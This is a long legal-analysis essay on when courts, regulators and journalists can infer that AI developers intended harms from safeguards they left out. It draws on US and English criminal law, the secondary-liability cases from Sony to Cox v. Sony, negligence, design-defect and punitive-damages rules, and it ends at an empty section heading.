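# Judging What AI Developers Intended from the Safeguards They Left Out

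## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers sometimes release a system without a safeguard they could have included. If the system is then used to hurt someone, people tend to dispute what the developer intended. The developer may have wanted the harm, accepted it as a side effect, taken a chance that none would occur, or never considered it. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the missing safeguard looks the same in every case.

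A hypothetical company is about to launch an image generator. Its engineers have built a filter to block sexual images of real people. The filter reduces the system's compliance with test prompts for such images from 40% to 4%, but it also wrongly blocks 3% of lawful requests. Turning the filter on by default would delay the launch by three weeks, so the company ships with it off.

If users send 1,000 requests like the test prompts, the company can expect about 400 sexual images of real people without the filter and about 40 with it. The filter would also mistakenly refuse about 30 of every 1,000 lawful requests. The facts do not include what anyone at the company was thinking, so somebody has to infer it.

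### Safeguards, and five ways of leaving one out

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, and developers can add safeguards at several stages. During training, they can remove dangerous material from the data and teach the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is finished, they can add filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model produces. At release, they can restrict access through age checks, limits on use, or not letting outsiders download the model. Afterwards, they can monitor for misuse and close accounts. The stage affects whether a missing safeguard can be added later. A company can add a filter to its own website after launch, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

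An omission can take any of five forms.

| Kind of omission | Example |
|---|---|
| Never built | A voice-cloning service launches with no check that the speaker agreed to the copying. |
| Built but withheld | A developer has a working detector for its own model's images and keeps it in-house. |
| Off by default | A chatbot's self-harm monitoring works only if the business customer turns it on. |
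| Removed | A companion app drops its age check after sign-ups fall. |
| Covers some risks and not others | A filter catches sexual images of celebrities and misses those of private people. |

The invented company's filter is off by default.

Criminal lawyers use "omission" more narrowly. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, defines an omission as a failure to act. A person is liable for an omission "unaccompanied by action" only if the offence expressly covers it or the law imposes a duty to act. That rule would probably not help the image company much, because launching a product and removing an age check are both actions.

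### The scale of mental states

The Code has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, from most to least blameworthy. Proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one, so nobody can escape a charge of recklessness by showing that they did the thing on purpose. All four fit the image company's conduct, depending on what its managers had in mind. (Which managers' thoughts count as the company's is a separate problem.)

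A person acts with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object". The managers acted with purpose if they wanted the sexual images, either as an end or as a means to something else, such as new subscribers. One way to check is to imagine that no user ever makes a sexual image. The managers wanted the images if they would then feel that their plan had failed, but not if they would feel relieved.

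A person acts knowingly when they are aware that a result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. The legal-education site LawShelf gives the example of a woman who bombs a plane to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. American prosecutors generally have to prove purpose, not just knowledge, when they accuse someone of helping another person commit a crime, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI. The distinction therefore matters to a company whose users do the actual harm.

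Whether the image company knew that its product would make a sexual image of someone depends on how many requests it expected. A single request has a 40% chance of success, which is a serious risk but well short of practical certainty. If each request succeeds or fails independently, the chance that ten requests all fail is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one sexual image is about 99.4%. Managers who had read the test results and expected even a few dozen users to ask would have known that somebody would end up in such an image, though not who.

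Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects developers from charges that require knowledge. That protection is weaker for a developer with test results, which show how often a model produces a given kind of output even though nobody can predict any single output.

However, with the filter on, about 125 requests give the same 99.4% chance of at least one success, so a company that installs the filter and has plenty of users also knows that some harm will get through. Nearly every developer of a popular product, careful or not, knows this much. An accuser who relies on such knowledge needs to say whether the company knew to expect one image of somebody or ten times as many images as the filter would have allowed.

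Users complicate matters further, because the Code's definition concerns results that a person's own conduct will cause, and here a user has to type the request. English courts have faced a similar problem with drugs. The CPS's *Homicide*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites a case in which one man supplied a drug to another, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, treated the second man as an informed adult who had made his own choice. The parallel is imperfect because the man who made that choice was also the one who died, whereas the people in the images made no choice.

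English law also differs in having no separate level of fault for knowledge. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, ranks fault as intention, recklessness and negligence in its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026). Virtual certainty is instead handled under a doctrine called "oblique" or "indirect" intention. The Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) gives the example of someone who pushes a person off a high cliff without aiming to kill. Death is virtually certain, so a jury may find that the pusher intended it.

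The threshold is high. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords replaced the conviction with manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. To find intention, the jury had to be sure he had realised that serious injury was virtually certain.

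Even then the jury may find intention but does not have to. According to the Law Commission, the legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth have objected that nobody has said when a jury should accept that death was virtually certain but still decline to find intention. So a manager who foresaw the images as certain and regretted them acted "knowingly" under the American code, but on the English murder test a jury could decide either way whether the manager "intended" them. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. Anyone who reads that a developer "intended" a harm should find out which vocabulary the writer is using.

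Wilful blindness is one step below actual knowledge, and courts often treat the two as equivalent. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that indifference to a known risk would not have been enough, but that the evidence supported a finding of wilful blindness. At the image company, a manager would be wilfully blind if they strongly suspected that the unfiltered system would make these images and ordered the engineers not to send over the test results, but not if they merely forgot to ask for them. The Model Penal Code has a looser rule that does not require deliberate avoidance. It treats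 awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Suppose the managers read the 40% figure, thought it quite possible that users would ask for such images, and went ahead to save three weeks. They were clearly aware of the risk, so the argument will be over whether it was justified. A large risk can still be worth taking, as it often is in surgery. Here the managers saved three weeks and spared 3% of lawful users a wrong refusal, but accepted about 360 extra sexual images of real people for every 1,000 requests. That looks like a bad trade, but it would not guarantee a conviction. When a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people, Indiana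 prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that executives had known of the flaw and put cost savings first. According to Just Security, the jury acquitted Ford.

Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. Managers who never opened the test results and sincerely believed that nobody would ask for such images would still be negligent if a reasonable developer would have looked. The Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care for criminal negligence, but an ordinary lapse can be enough in a civil claim for damages. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, describes the civil test as whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken the precaution that the defendant neglected. She adds that the reasonable person is not the average person, who occasionally texts while driving. The image company therefore cannot clear itself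 just by showing that its rivals also launch without filters.

### Intending the omission and intending the harm

In every version of the story, the managers deliberately shipped with the filter off, but only the managers who acted with purpose wanted the images.

A developer can intend to leave out a safeguard without intending the harm it would have prevented. The Model Penal Code makes this distinction by defining purpose separately for conduct and for its result. Under the Code, a developer can act purposely in shipping without the filter but recklessly or negligently with respect to the resulting images.

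A California case shows that someone can knowingly leave out a safeguard, and be gravely at fault for it, without intending the harm that follows. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs with a record of about thirty threatening or out-of-control incidents. People advised her to muzzle them, but she kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. According to Just Security, the murder charge did not depend on her having wanted anyone to die. The state's Supreme Court held that the charge required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life.

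Ordinary language hides the difference. Consider three statements about the image company:

- It deliberately left out the filter against sexual images of real people.
- It deliberately let users make sexual images of real people.
- It wanted users to make sexual images of real people.

The facts establish the first statement. The last would need evidence about what the managers hoped for, and there is none. The middle one is misleading because it can mean either that the company chose the setting that made the images possible or that it chose the images. A reader who accepts the weaker meaning can easily go on to assume the stronger one. The wording makes this mistake easier, since it is hard to describe a missing filter without naming the harm it was meant to prevent, and so "deliberately" ends up a few words away from "sexual images".

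In the *Global-Tech* opinion, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out the same ambiguity using the example of a used-car salesman who "induced" a customer to buy a damaged car. The salesman meant to sell the car, but it is unclear from this description whether he knew about the damage.

Developers' defenders make the opposite mistake. "We never intended anyone to be hurt" may be true, but it answers only the charge of purpose. An innocent motive does not settle much either. The CPS reminds prosecutors that intent is different from motive and that they need not prove the defendant wanted the outcome. The company's motive was to launch on time, but its managers could still have been certain that the images would follow.

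The omission is still evidence about intent, though one would expect it both from a company that wanted the images and from a company in a hurry.

### Who makes the judgment

Courts judge intent most formally. In a criminal trial in England the jury must be "sure" of guilt, and *Are you sure?*, a survey by McKeown, Keane and Stares, points to a serious risk that jurors take this to mean absolutely certain. Courts are cautious because a wrong finding of intent can send someone to prison, or keep them there longer than they deserve. It also mislabels what they did, which the Law Commission counts as an injustice in itself. Under its principle of "fair labelling", the name of an offence should reflect the wrong that the person committed, for the sake of victims and their families as well as offenders. A mistaken acquittal also does harm, mostly to the people in the images.

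Regulators can often order a company to turn on a filter without deciding what its managers wanted. If they do rule on intent and wrongly find malice, they may punish a firm that would have fixed the problem on request, and other firms may decide it is safer not to run tests. If they wrongly find good faith, they may accept a promise the company does not plan to keep.

Safety reviewers, who assess a system before or after launch, care about the managers' state of mind mainly because it helps predict what they will decide next. Being too suspicious of the image company delays the launch by three weeks, which is less serious than the harm to strangers that comes from being too trusting. A reviewer can therefore reasonably ask for the filter on much weaker evidence than a jury would need to convict.

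Journalists usually work fast and from a fraction of the documents. If a headline wrongly says that a company wanted sexual images of real people, many readers will never see the correction, and the company may sue for libel. But too much caution leaves readers unwarned about a product they are using. Often the accurate word is "reckless", which is still a serious criticism. Customers have the most freedom. A school choosing an image generator can reject this one on a suspicion too weak for any court to act on, and it loses very little if the suspicion is wrong.

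## When courts treat a missing safeguard as proof of intent

A person who uses a product to commit a wrong is usually the only one legally responsible for it. Under the US rules described here, the supplier can also be responsible, but only if it meant to help. A missing safeguard can be part of the proof of that intent. The Supreme Court has considered how much weight to give such evidence in cases about copied films, morphine, terrorism, guns and pirated music, and in none of them was it enough by itself.

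The cases apply the rules on contributory infringement and on aiding and abetting. Contributory infringement lets a copyright owner sue a company over its customers' copying. Under aiding and abetting, a person who helps someone else commit a crime, and sometimes a civil wrong, is also liable for it. Rules of this kind matter to the image company because its users, not its managers, ask for the sexual images.

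### Video recorders and file sharing

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that some owners were using to tape the studios' films from television. The studios wanted the trial court either to stop the sales or to make Sony build machines that could not record copyrighted broadcasts, so their complaint was partly about a missing safeguard. Sony had only warned buyers, in the instruction booklet, that taping copyrighted programmes might be illegal.

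In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the studios by five votes to four. Most owners used Sony's video recorder to record a programme and watch it once at a more convenient time, which the Court considered lawful. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The majority took this idea from patent law. A court can fairly presume that a seller intended infringement if the product has no other use, but the sale alone does not establish intent if the product has other real uses.

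Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast were giving away programs that let people copy files from one another's computers. The files didn't pass through the companies' servers, so the companies couldn't see which ones people copied, but they knew that most people wanted the programs to download copyrighted files. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. A lower court thought that *Sony* protected the companies anyway, since people could also use the software to share public domain works such as Shakespeare's plays.

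The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). *Sony* barred courts from presuming intent from a product's design and sale, but it did not require them to ignore other evidence of intent. A company is liable for the resulting infringement if its words or other active steps show that it distributed a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright."

The Court singled out three kinds of evidence. The most important was that both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners were then suing. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking where Napster's users went "when the lights went off", and its chief technology officer said that the company wanted to be sued for the publicity. The record did not show whether StreamCast ever released its draft advertisements, but the Court used them because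 a draft can show a company's aim even if no customer sees it.

The next kind of evidence was the missing safeguard, since neither company had tried to develop a filter or any other way to reduce infringement. Grokster had emailed warnings to some users but never blocked anyone, and StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor the network. The Court said the failure to develop such tools "underscores" the companies' intentional facilitation of infringement. The last kind of evidence was the business model. Both companies sold advertising, so they earned more as use increased, and most of the use was infringing. The Court said the business model alone would not have justified an inference of unlawful intent.

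The same limit applies to the missing filters. Under footnote 12 of the opinion, a court may not hold a company liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement" if its product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent.

The footnote and the word "underscores" are easier to reconcile if evidence is kept separate from duty. The lower court had ignored the missing filters because the companies had no duty to police their users. But failing to do something can be evidence of intent even when there was no duty to do it. A host has no duty to lock the drinks cabinet, but if he has invited a group of teenagers and told them where the whisky is, leaving it unlocked is further evidence of what he intended. Under footnote 12, a missing safeguard can't prove the case without other evidence of intent, such as the host's invitation. Otherwise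 every maker of a recorder or a photocopier would have to fit a filter or risk a lawsuit, a requirement the Court had declined to impose in *Sony*.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote separately in *Grokster*, gave a practical reason for caution. The studios said that filtering would be easy, but Grokster and several apparently disinterested computer scientists disagreed. Breyer doubted that judges could settle such disputes, and he thought one merit of the *Sony* rule was that they often would not have to. His worry applies less to the image company, which has already built a filter and measured what it does.

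### Helping with someone else's crime

Accomplice law also distinguishes knowing about a crime from intending to help it, and an old drug case shows how a supplier can go from one to the other. Direct Sales, a mail-order wholesaler in Buffalo, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. By late 1939 it was sending him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so Tate was receiving 25 to 30 times that yearly amount of morphine every month.

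The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). It accepted that a seller who knew about a buyer's illegal plans might still not be guilty if the seller did nothing to encourage the purchases. Direct Sales had encouraged them by giving 50% discounts and offering up to 5,000 tablets at a time, when many competitors listed no more than 100. It once sent Tate a sticker suggesting that he anticipate his future needs. It also had a stake in the crime, since it knew that its profits from these sales could come only from Tate's illegal trade.

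Direct Sales did have some safeguards. In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The company then stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets and stopped filling Tate's orders for more than 1,000. But it kept selling him 1,000 at a time, and when he asked for 1,100, it shipped 1,000 and advised him to order the other 100 on a separate form. When the Bureau suggested ending the discounts, the company built them into its ordinary price. Partial safeguards like these can look worse than none, because they show that the supplier understood the problem and worked around the remedy.

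The kind of product also mattered to the Court, which contrasted morphine and machine guns with sugar and toy pistols. High-pressure selling of sugar proves little, because there are always more people who might lawfully buy it. The lawful market for morphine was nearly fixed, so a seller who pushed for more sales was mostly increasing illegal ones.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued several social-media companies, alleging that the companies knew the group's supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money but did not take down the accounts. The claim failed, even though the companies could have done more to reduce the harm. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) that the companies had dealt with ISIS as they dealt with their billion-plus other users, gave it no special treatment or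 encouragement, and "at most allegedly stood back and watched".

The *Smith & Wesson* case came closer to a complaint about product safety. Mexico sued seven American gunmakers over weapons that traffickers were carrying to its drug cartels. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most lawsuits over criminal misuse of guns but makes an exception if the manufacturer knowingly broke a gun law. Mexico tried to use the exception by accusing the gunmakers of aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers.

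Mexico's main allegation was that the gunmakers knowingly supplied rogue dealers. The Court found this speculative, because the companies sold to independent distributors and Mexico had not identified the dealers. Mexico also pointed to missing safeguards, saying that the companies should have stopped dealers from selling in bulk or from their homes, and should have monitored their sales. The Court agreed that responsible manufacturers "might well" do such things. But it called these omissions "passive nonfeasance", which rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the law separately imposes a duty to act.

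Mexico also objected that criminals could scratch off the guns' serial numbers. Federal law did not require tamper-proof numbers, and the Court held that selling guns without them did not show that the companies had joined in the crimes. Mexico also cited the marketing of military-style rifles and of Colt pistols with names such as "El Jefe" and "Emiliano Zapata 1911". The Court answered that many law-abiding people buy those rifles, and that the pistols might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

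*Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the decision, criticizes the distinction between acting and failing to act. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the same accident can be described as an act (he drove into her) or an omission (he did not brake). A court needs a baseline of normal behaviour to choose between these descriptions. Established companies can offer their long sales records as that baseline, which makes continuing to supply a bad customer look like doing nothing new.

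The comment also argues that Congress wanted to keep some of this liability. A gunmaker had allegedly continued to supply a shop whose guns kept disappearing, and in 2002 two snipers killed ten people in and around Washington with a rifle from that shop. Congress later added the words about aiding and abetting, and supporters of the law said that cases like the one over the sniper shootings could go ahead. But the comment concedes that Mexico's case may have been weaker, because the sniper case concerned a single named dealer.

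The driver example is hard to apply to software because the same conduct can sound like an act or an omission. The image company "launched an unfiltered generator", but it is equally true that it "did not switch on its filter". *Direct Sales* and *Taamneh* suggest a better test, which is whether the supplier did anything for the wrongdoers that it did not do for everyone else. The result does not depend on wording, but the test favours a company that is equally careless in serving everyone, which is close to what critics accuse AI developers of doing.

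### Cox v. Sony

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices that someone on a particular connection was sharing music illegally. Cox used warnings and suspensions, and threatened permanent disconnection after 13 notices. In that time it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies also quoted employees who preferred to protect subscription revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the sum but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

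The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing either that the provider induced infringement, actively encouraging it as Grokster did, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its internet service has many lawful uses.

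Thomas counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had discouraged infringement. The safeguards Cox lacked counted for almost nothing against it, because there was no other evidence of encouragement for their absence to reinforce. The majority relied on *Grokster* and did not overrule it, so a missing filter presumably still "underscores" intent when a company has also tried to attract wrongdoers.

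Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to allowing only two ways to prove intent. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting available. Under the common law, she noted, someone who acts while certain or substantially certain of a result can count as intending it. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it. She also complained that the majority had made a federal safe harbour pointless. Congress had protected internet providers from lawsuits if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but under the new rule a provider could serve every infringer "without lifting a finger" and not need that protection.

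Cox also won under Sotomayor's approach, because it knew too little about who was infringing. A notice identified a connection, which might serve a family, a neighbour with the password, or the thousands of customers of a smaller internet company. Cox could be nearly certain that somebody on the connection would infringe again, but it couldn't tell who. Sotomayor thought this knowledge was too vague to show that Cox intended to help any particular infringer.

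Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, say that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", though they warn critics not to lose sight of the larger picture. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the decision seems to reject an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, expects copyright owners to find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do. But the law firm Baker Botts, in *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case*, cautions clients that abandoning existing protections could support other legal theories and provoke Congress.

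### Choosing not to know

A company has a reason to avoid knowledge that could hurt it. Aimster, another file-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges and then argued that it could not know what they were copying. In *In re Aimster* (2003) the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected this argument. Judge Richard Posner wrote that wilful blindness is knowledge under copyright law. He did not object to encryption itself, which protects privacy, but Aimster's tutorial had used only copyrighted music in its examples of file sharing, and the company could not show that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

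According to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Seventh Circuit called aiding and abetting "the criminal counterpart to contributory infringement". Posner illustrated the connection with two businesses. A shop that sells slinky dresses does not aid prostitution, even if the owner knows that some customers are prostitutes, but the owner of a massage parlour that in fact sells only sex does.

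*Global-Tech v. SEB* extended wilful blindness to patents in 2011. The case concerned a manufacturer that had bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

*Global-Tech* requires deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact, so much of what critics call turning a blind eye does not count as wilful blindness. StreamCast appears to have taken such a step when it blocked the internet addresses of organisations it thought were monitoring its network. Grokster's founder said he often answered users' emails without reading them in full, which could be mere carelessness. Mexico accused the gunmakers of a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach", but the Court treated their failure to monitor dealers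 as simple inaction. An AI developer that never tests whether its model can produce sexual images of real people is in much the same position as the gunmakers. A developer whose managers cancel that test because the early results look bad is closer to StreamCast.

Proof of wilful blindness at most lets a court treat the company as if it had known. After *Cox*, knowledge alone does not prove contributory infringement, so wilful blindness alone cannot prove it either. Such proof is more useful where the law requires only knowledge, or where a court follows Sotomayor and infers intent from near-certainty about a particular wrongdoer.

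### Three AI products

Suppose fraudsters use a general-purpose chatbot to write scam emails, and its maker could have added a scam detector but did not. *Taamneh* and *Cox* both point to no liability, because nearly everything people do with the chatbot is lawful and the maker treats fraudsters like everyone else. The missing detector hardly changes that. The result would change if the maker's sales staff offered a discount to a customer they knew was running a scam, because that would resemble the dealings between Direct Sales and Tate.

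The image company that left its filter off has a worse record, but the result is probably the same. Its generator makes landscapes, logos and much else, so it would be hard to call it tailored to sexual images of real people. That leaves inducement, and the known facts don't show that the company encouraged anyone to make such images. Under footnote 12, evidence like the unused filter is insufficient by itself. It would matter much more if the company had also planned internally to win over the users of a rival that had just banned such images, or had forecast that most paying subscribers would come for them.

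The filter both helps and hurts the image company's case. Grokster and StreamCast never tried to build one, whereas the image company spent time and money on the problem, which suggests it did not want the images. But it cannot claim that filtering was impossible, because its own tests showed the filter working.

The company also learned from those tests that some users would obtain the images, but not which users, and Sotomayor would probably want to know that. The company could find out from a complaint after launch. Suppose a school reports that one account has made dozens of sexual images of a pupil, and the company confirms the report but leaves the account open. It would then know far more than Cox did about who was responsible.

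An app whose only function is to turn an ordinary picture of a clothed person into a fake nude is the easy case, because it comes close to being tailored to a wrong. The seller might reply that adults can upload pictures of themselves or of consenting partners. In *Grokster*, Breyer considered a similar argument about descramblers, devices for unlocking scrambled television signals. He thought *Sony* did not protect them "even if one could theoretically use a descrambler in a noninfringing way", because the lawful use has to be plausible. If the seller promises customers that they can undress anyone, it is also inducing the wrong. The missing filter adds almost nothing to this case, since a filter that blocked sexual images of real people would block the app's only function.

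### Where the comparison with AI may fail

All of these rules assume that somebody else commits the wrong. Sony's customers made the recordings, and Cox's subscribers shared the songs. Breyer made this point twice in *Grokster*. He wrote that holding the maker of a copying technology liable is exceptional because the maker "does not himself engage in unlawful copying".

An image generator is different because the company's system, usually running on the company's computers, produces a new picture from the name and short description a user types. A court could decide that the company made the picture. It would then not need to ask whether the company induced a user or tailored its product to wrongdoing. It would ask what state of mind the law requires of someone who makes such an image, which may be less than purpose for some offences or civil claims.

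The company can answer that a photocopier also does the physical work, and nobody thinks its manufacturer copied the book. But a photocopier's user brings the page to be copied, whereas the image company's user may bring only a name, and the system supplies the body, the pose and the lighting. The comparison suits the undressing app a little better, since its user uploads a photograph, but the software still invents the part that causes the harm.

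The company also keeps more control than Sony did. According to *Sony*, the manufacturer's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. A company that runs its own generator handles each request, can record it, and can turn the filter on for everyone at any time. This weakens the argument that it merely put a product on the market. A developer that lets people download its model gives up most of that control, because users then make the images on their own machines. Its position is much closer to that of a company that sold video recorders.

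Some of the reasoning depends on particular statutes. *Smith & Wesson* applied a law that Congress had passed to protect gunmakers, and the Court said that omissions are especially weak evidence in "an already highly regulated industry", a description that fits gunmaking but mostly doesn't fit AI. *Cox* interpreted copyright law. Accomplice liability also requires that someone else commit a wrong, so if a user breaks no law by making a sexual image of a real person, the company can't be liable as an accomplice.

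In *Sony*, the Supreme Court balanced copyright owners' control over copying against everyone else's freedom to trade in useful machines. A judge might weigh these interests differently when the injury is a fake nude of a schoolgirl rather than a lost video sale. The judge might also avoid that question, since a developer can be liable for a missing safeguard under negligence or product liability law without any proof of intent.

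## Legal rules that reach a missing safeguard without proof of intent

A court can decide most claims over a missing safeguard without determining what the developer intended. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and in a design claim, whether the product should have been safer. The developer's state of mind matters if the injured person also seeks punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

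### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused an injury. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the standard of care is objective. Neither an unpaid hobbyist nor a paid expert can plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but a reasonable developer doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use yet.

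The missing safeguard is evidence that the developer fell short. American judges sometimes weigh such evidence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the three-week delay would cost the image company $900,000, and users will make 10,000 requests like the test prompts. The filter would prevent about 3,600 sexual images of real people. If users also make a million lawful requests, the filter would wrongly block 30,000 of them, which adds $90,000 if the annoyance of each is valued at $3. The total cost is $990,000, or $275 for each image prevented. On these figures, leaving the filter off was careless if each image does its victim at least $275 of harm,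 and few juries would value the harm at less than that.

A woman who finds a sexual image of herself would still have to show that the filter would have prevented it. The test results help her, because the filter stops nine out of ten images that the system would otherwise make. The company's best answer is that users can try again. If each attempt is independent, a user who tries 17 times has about an even chance of getting an image past the filter, and a more persistent one would probably succeed. Her claim could therefore depend on how determined the user who made her image was.

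The company might also blame the user. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts now tend to excuse a defendant from liability for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. The image company can hardly claim it was, since it wrote test prompts for this misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that "foreseeability" is a pliable concept. Some courts have shielded gunmakers even from foreseeable misuse because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society, and state courts could split similarly over AI.

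Injury may be harder to prove than carelessness. Negligence law mainly compensates bodily harm and property damage. Choi points out that courts often refuse claims for emotional distress alone and dismiss many privacy harms as too diffuse. If nobody has been hurt yet, there is no negligence claim, however reckless the launch was.

### Defective design

Under product liability law, a plaintiff has to show that the product was defective, not what its makers intended. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of this law, which many state courts follow, has a test that fits missing safeguards well. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe".

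Plaintiffs usually have to hire an expert to describe a safer product the manufacturer could have made. Here the image company's engineers have already built one and measured how well it works. The filter counted partly in the company's favour on intent, but in a design claim it mostly helps the plaintiff by proving that a safer version was feasible.

California makes the plaintiff's task easier. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. The image company would have to persuade the jury that saving three weeks and avoiding a 3% rate of wrong refusals justified a tenfold increase in these images.

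All this assumes that an image generator is a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, most courts that have considered the question have said that software is a product only if it is part of a physical object. Choi says it is unclear whether "product" fits a system that teams of people continually manage behind the scenes. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI, in a case Megan Garcia brought after her son's suicide. The parties later agreed in principle to settle, and the law firm Hollingsworth LLP still lists whether AI systems are products or services as an open question.

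Classification as a product may matter less than it seems. Choi observes that courts first meant product liability to be strict, requiring no proof of fault, but now decide most of these cases by asking what was reasonable. A plaintiff who cannot establish that something is a product can often make nearly the same case in negligence.

### Punitive damages

In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression, or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than compensation requires. Section 3294 of the state's Civil Code defines malice as either conduct that the defendant intended to cause injury or "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the state's Supreme Court said that conscious disregard means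 being aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failing to avoid them.

A Californian jury can find that a company acted with malice even if nobody there wanted to hurt anyone. This kind of malice is closer to recklessness, although the conduct must also be despicable. Because the word ordinarily suggests spite, a reader who sees it in a headline about a verdict can easily think the jury found that the company meant to cause harm.

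A missing safeguard supports a finding of conscious disregard if someone senior knew what leaving it out would do. Ford's Pinto is the classic example. An Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide, but in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire. Crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and Ford knew of fixes that would have cost a few dollars per car, but its managers put them off to save money. The rejected fixes were evidence that the managers knew the danger and had a choice.

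Section 3294 also allows punitive damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, or authorised or approved the malicious conduct. If an engineer at the image company read the 40% figure but no executive did, the plaintiff could win compensation but probably not punitive damages. If the chief executive read it and launched anyway to save three weeks, a jury could find conscious disregard. The company would reply that the 3% rate of wrong refusals was a legitimate worry, which would make the decision look less despicable.

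### The social media verdicts of 2026

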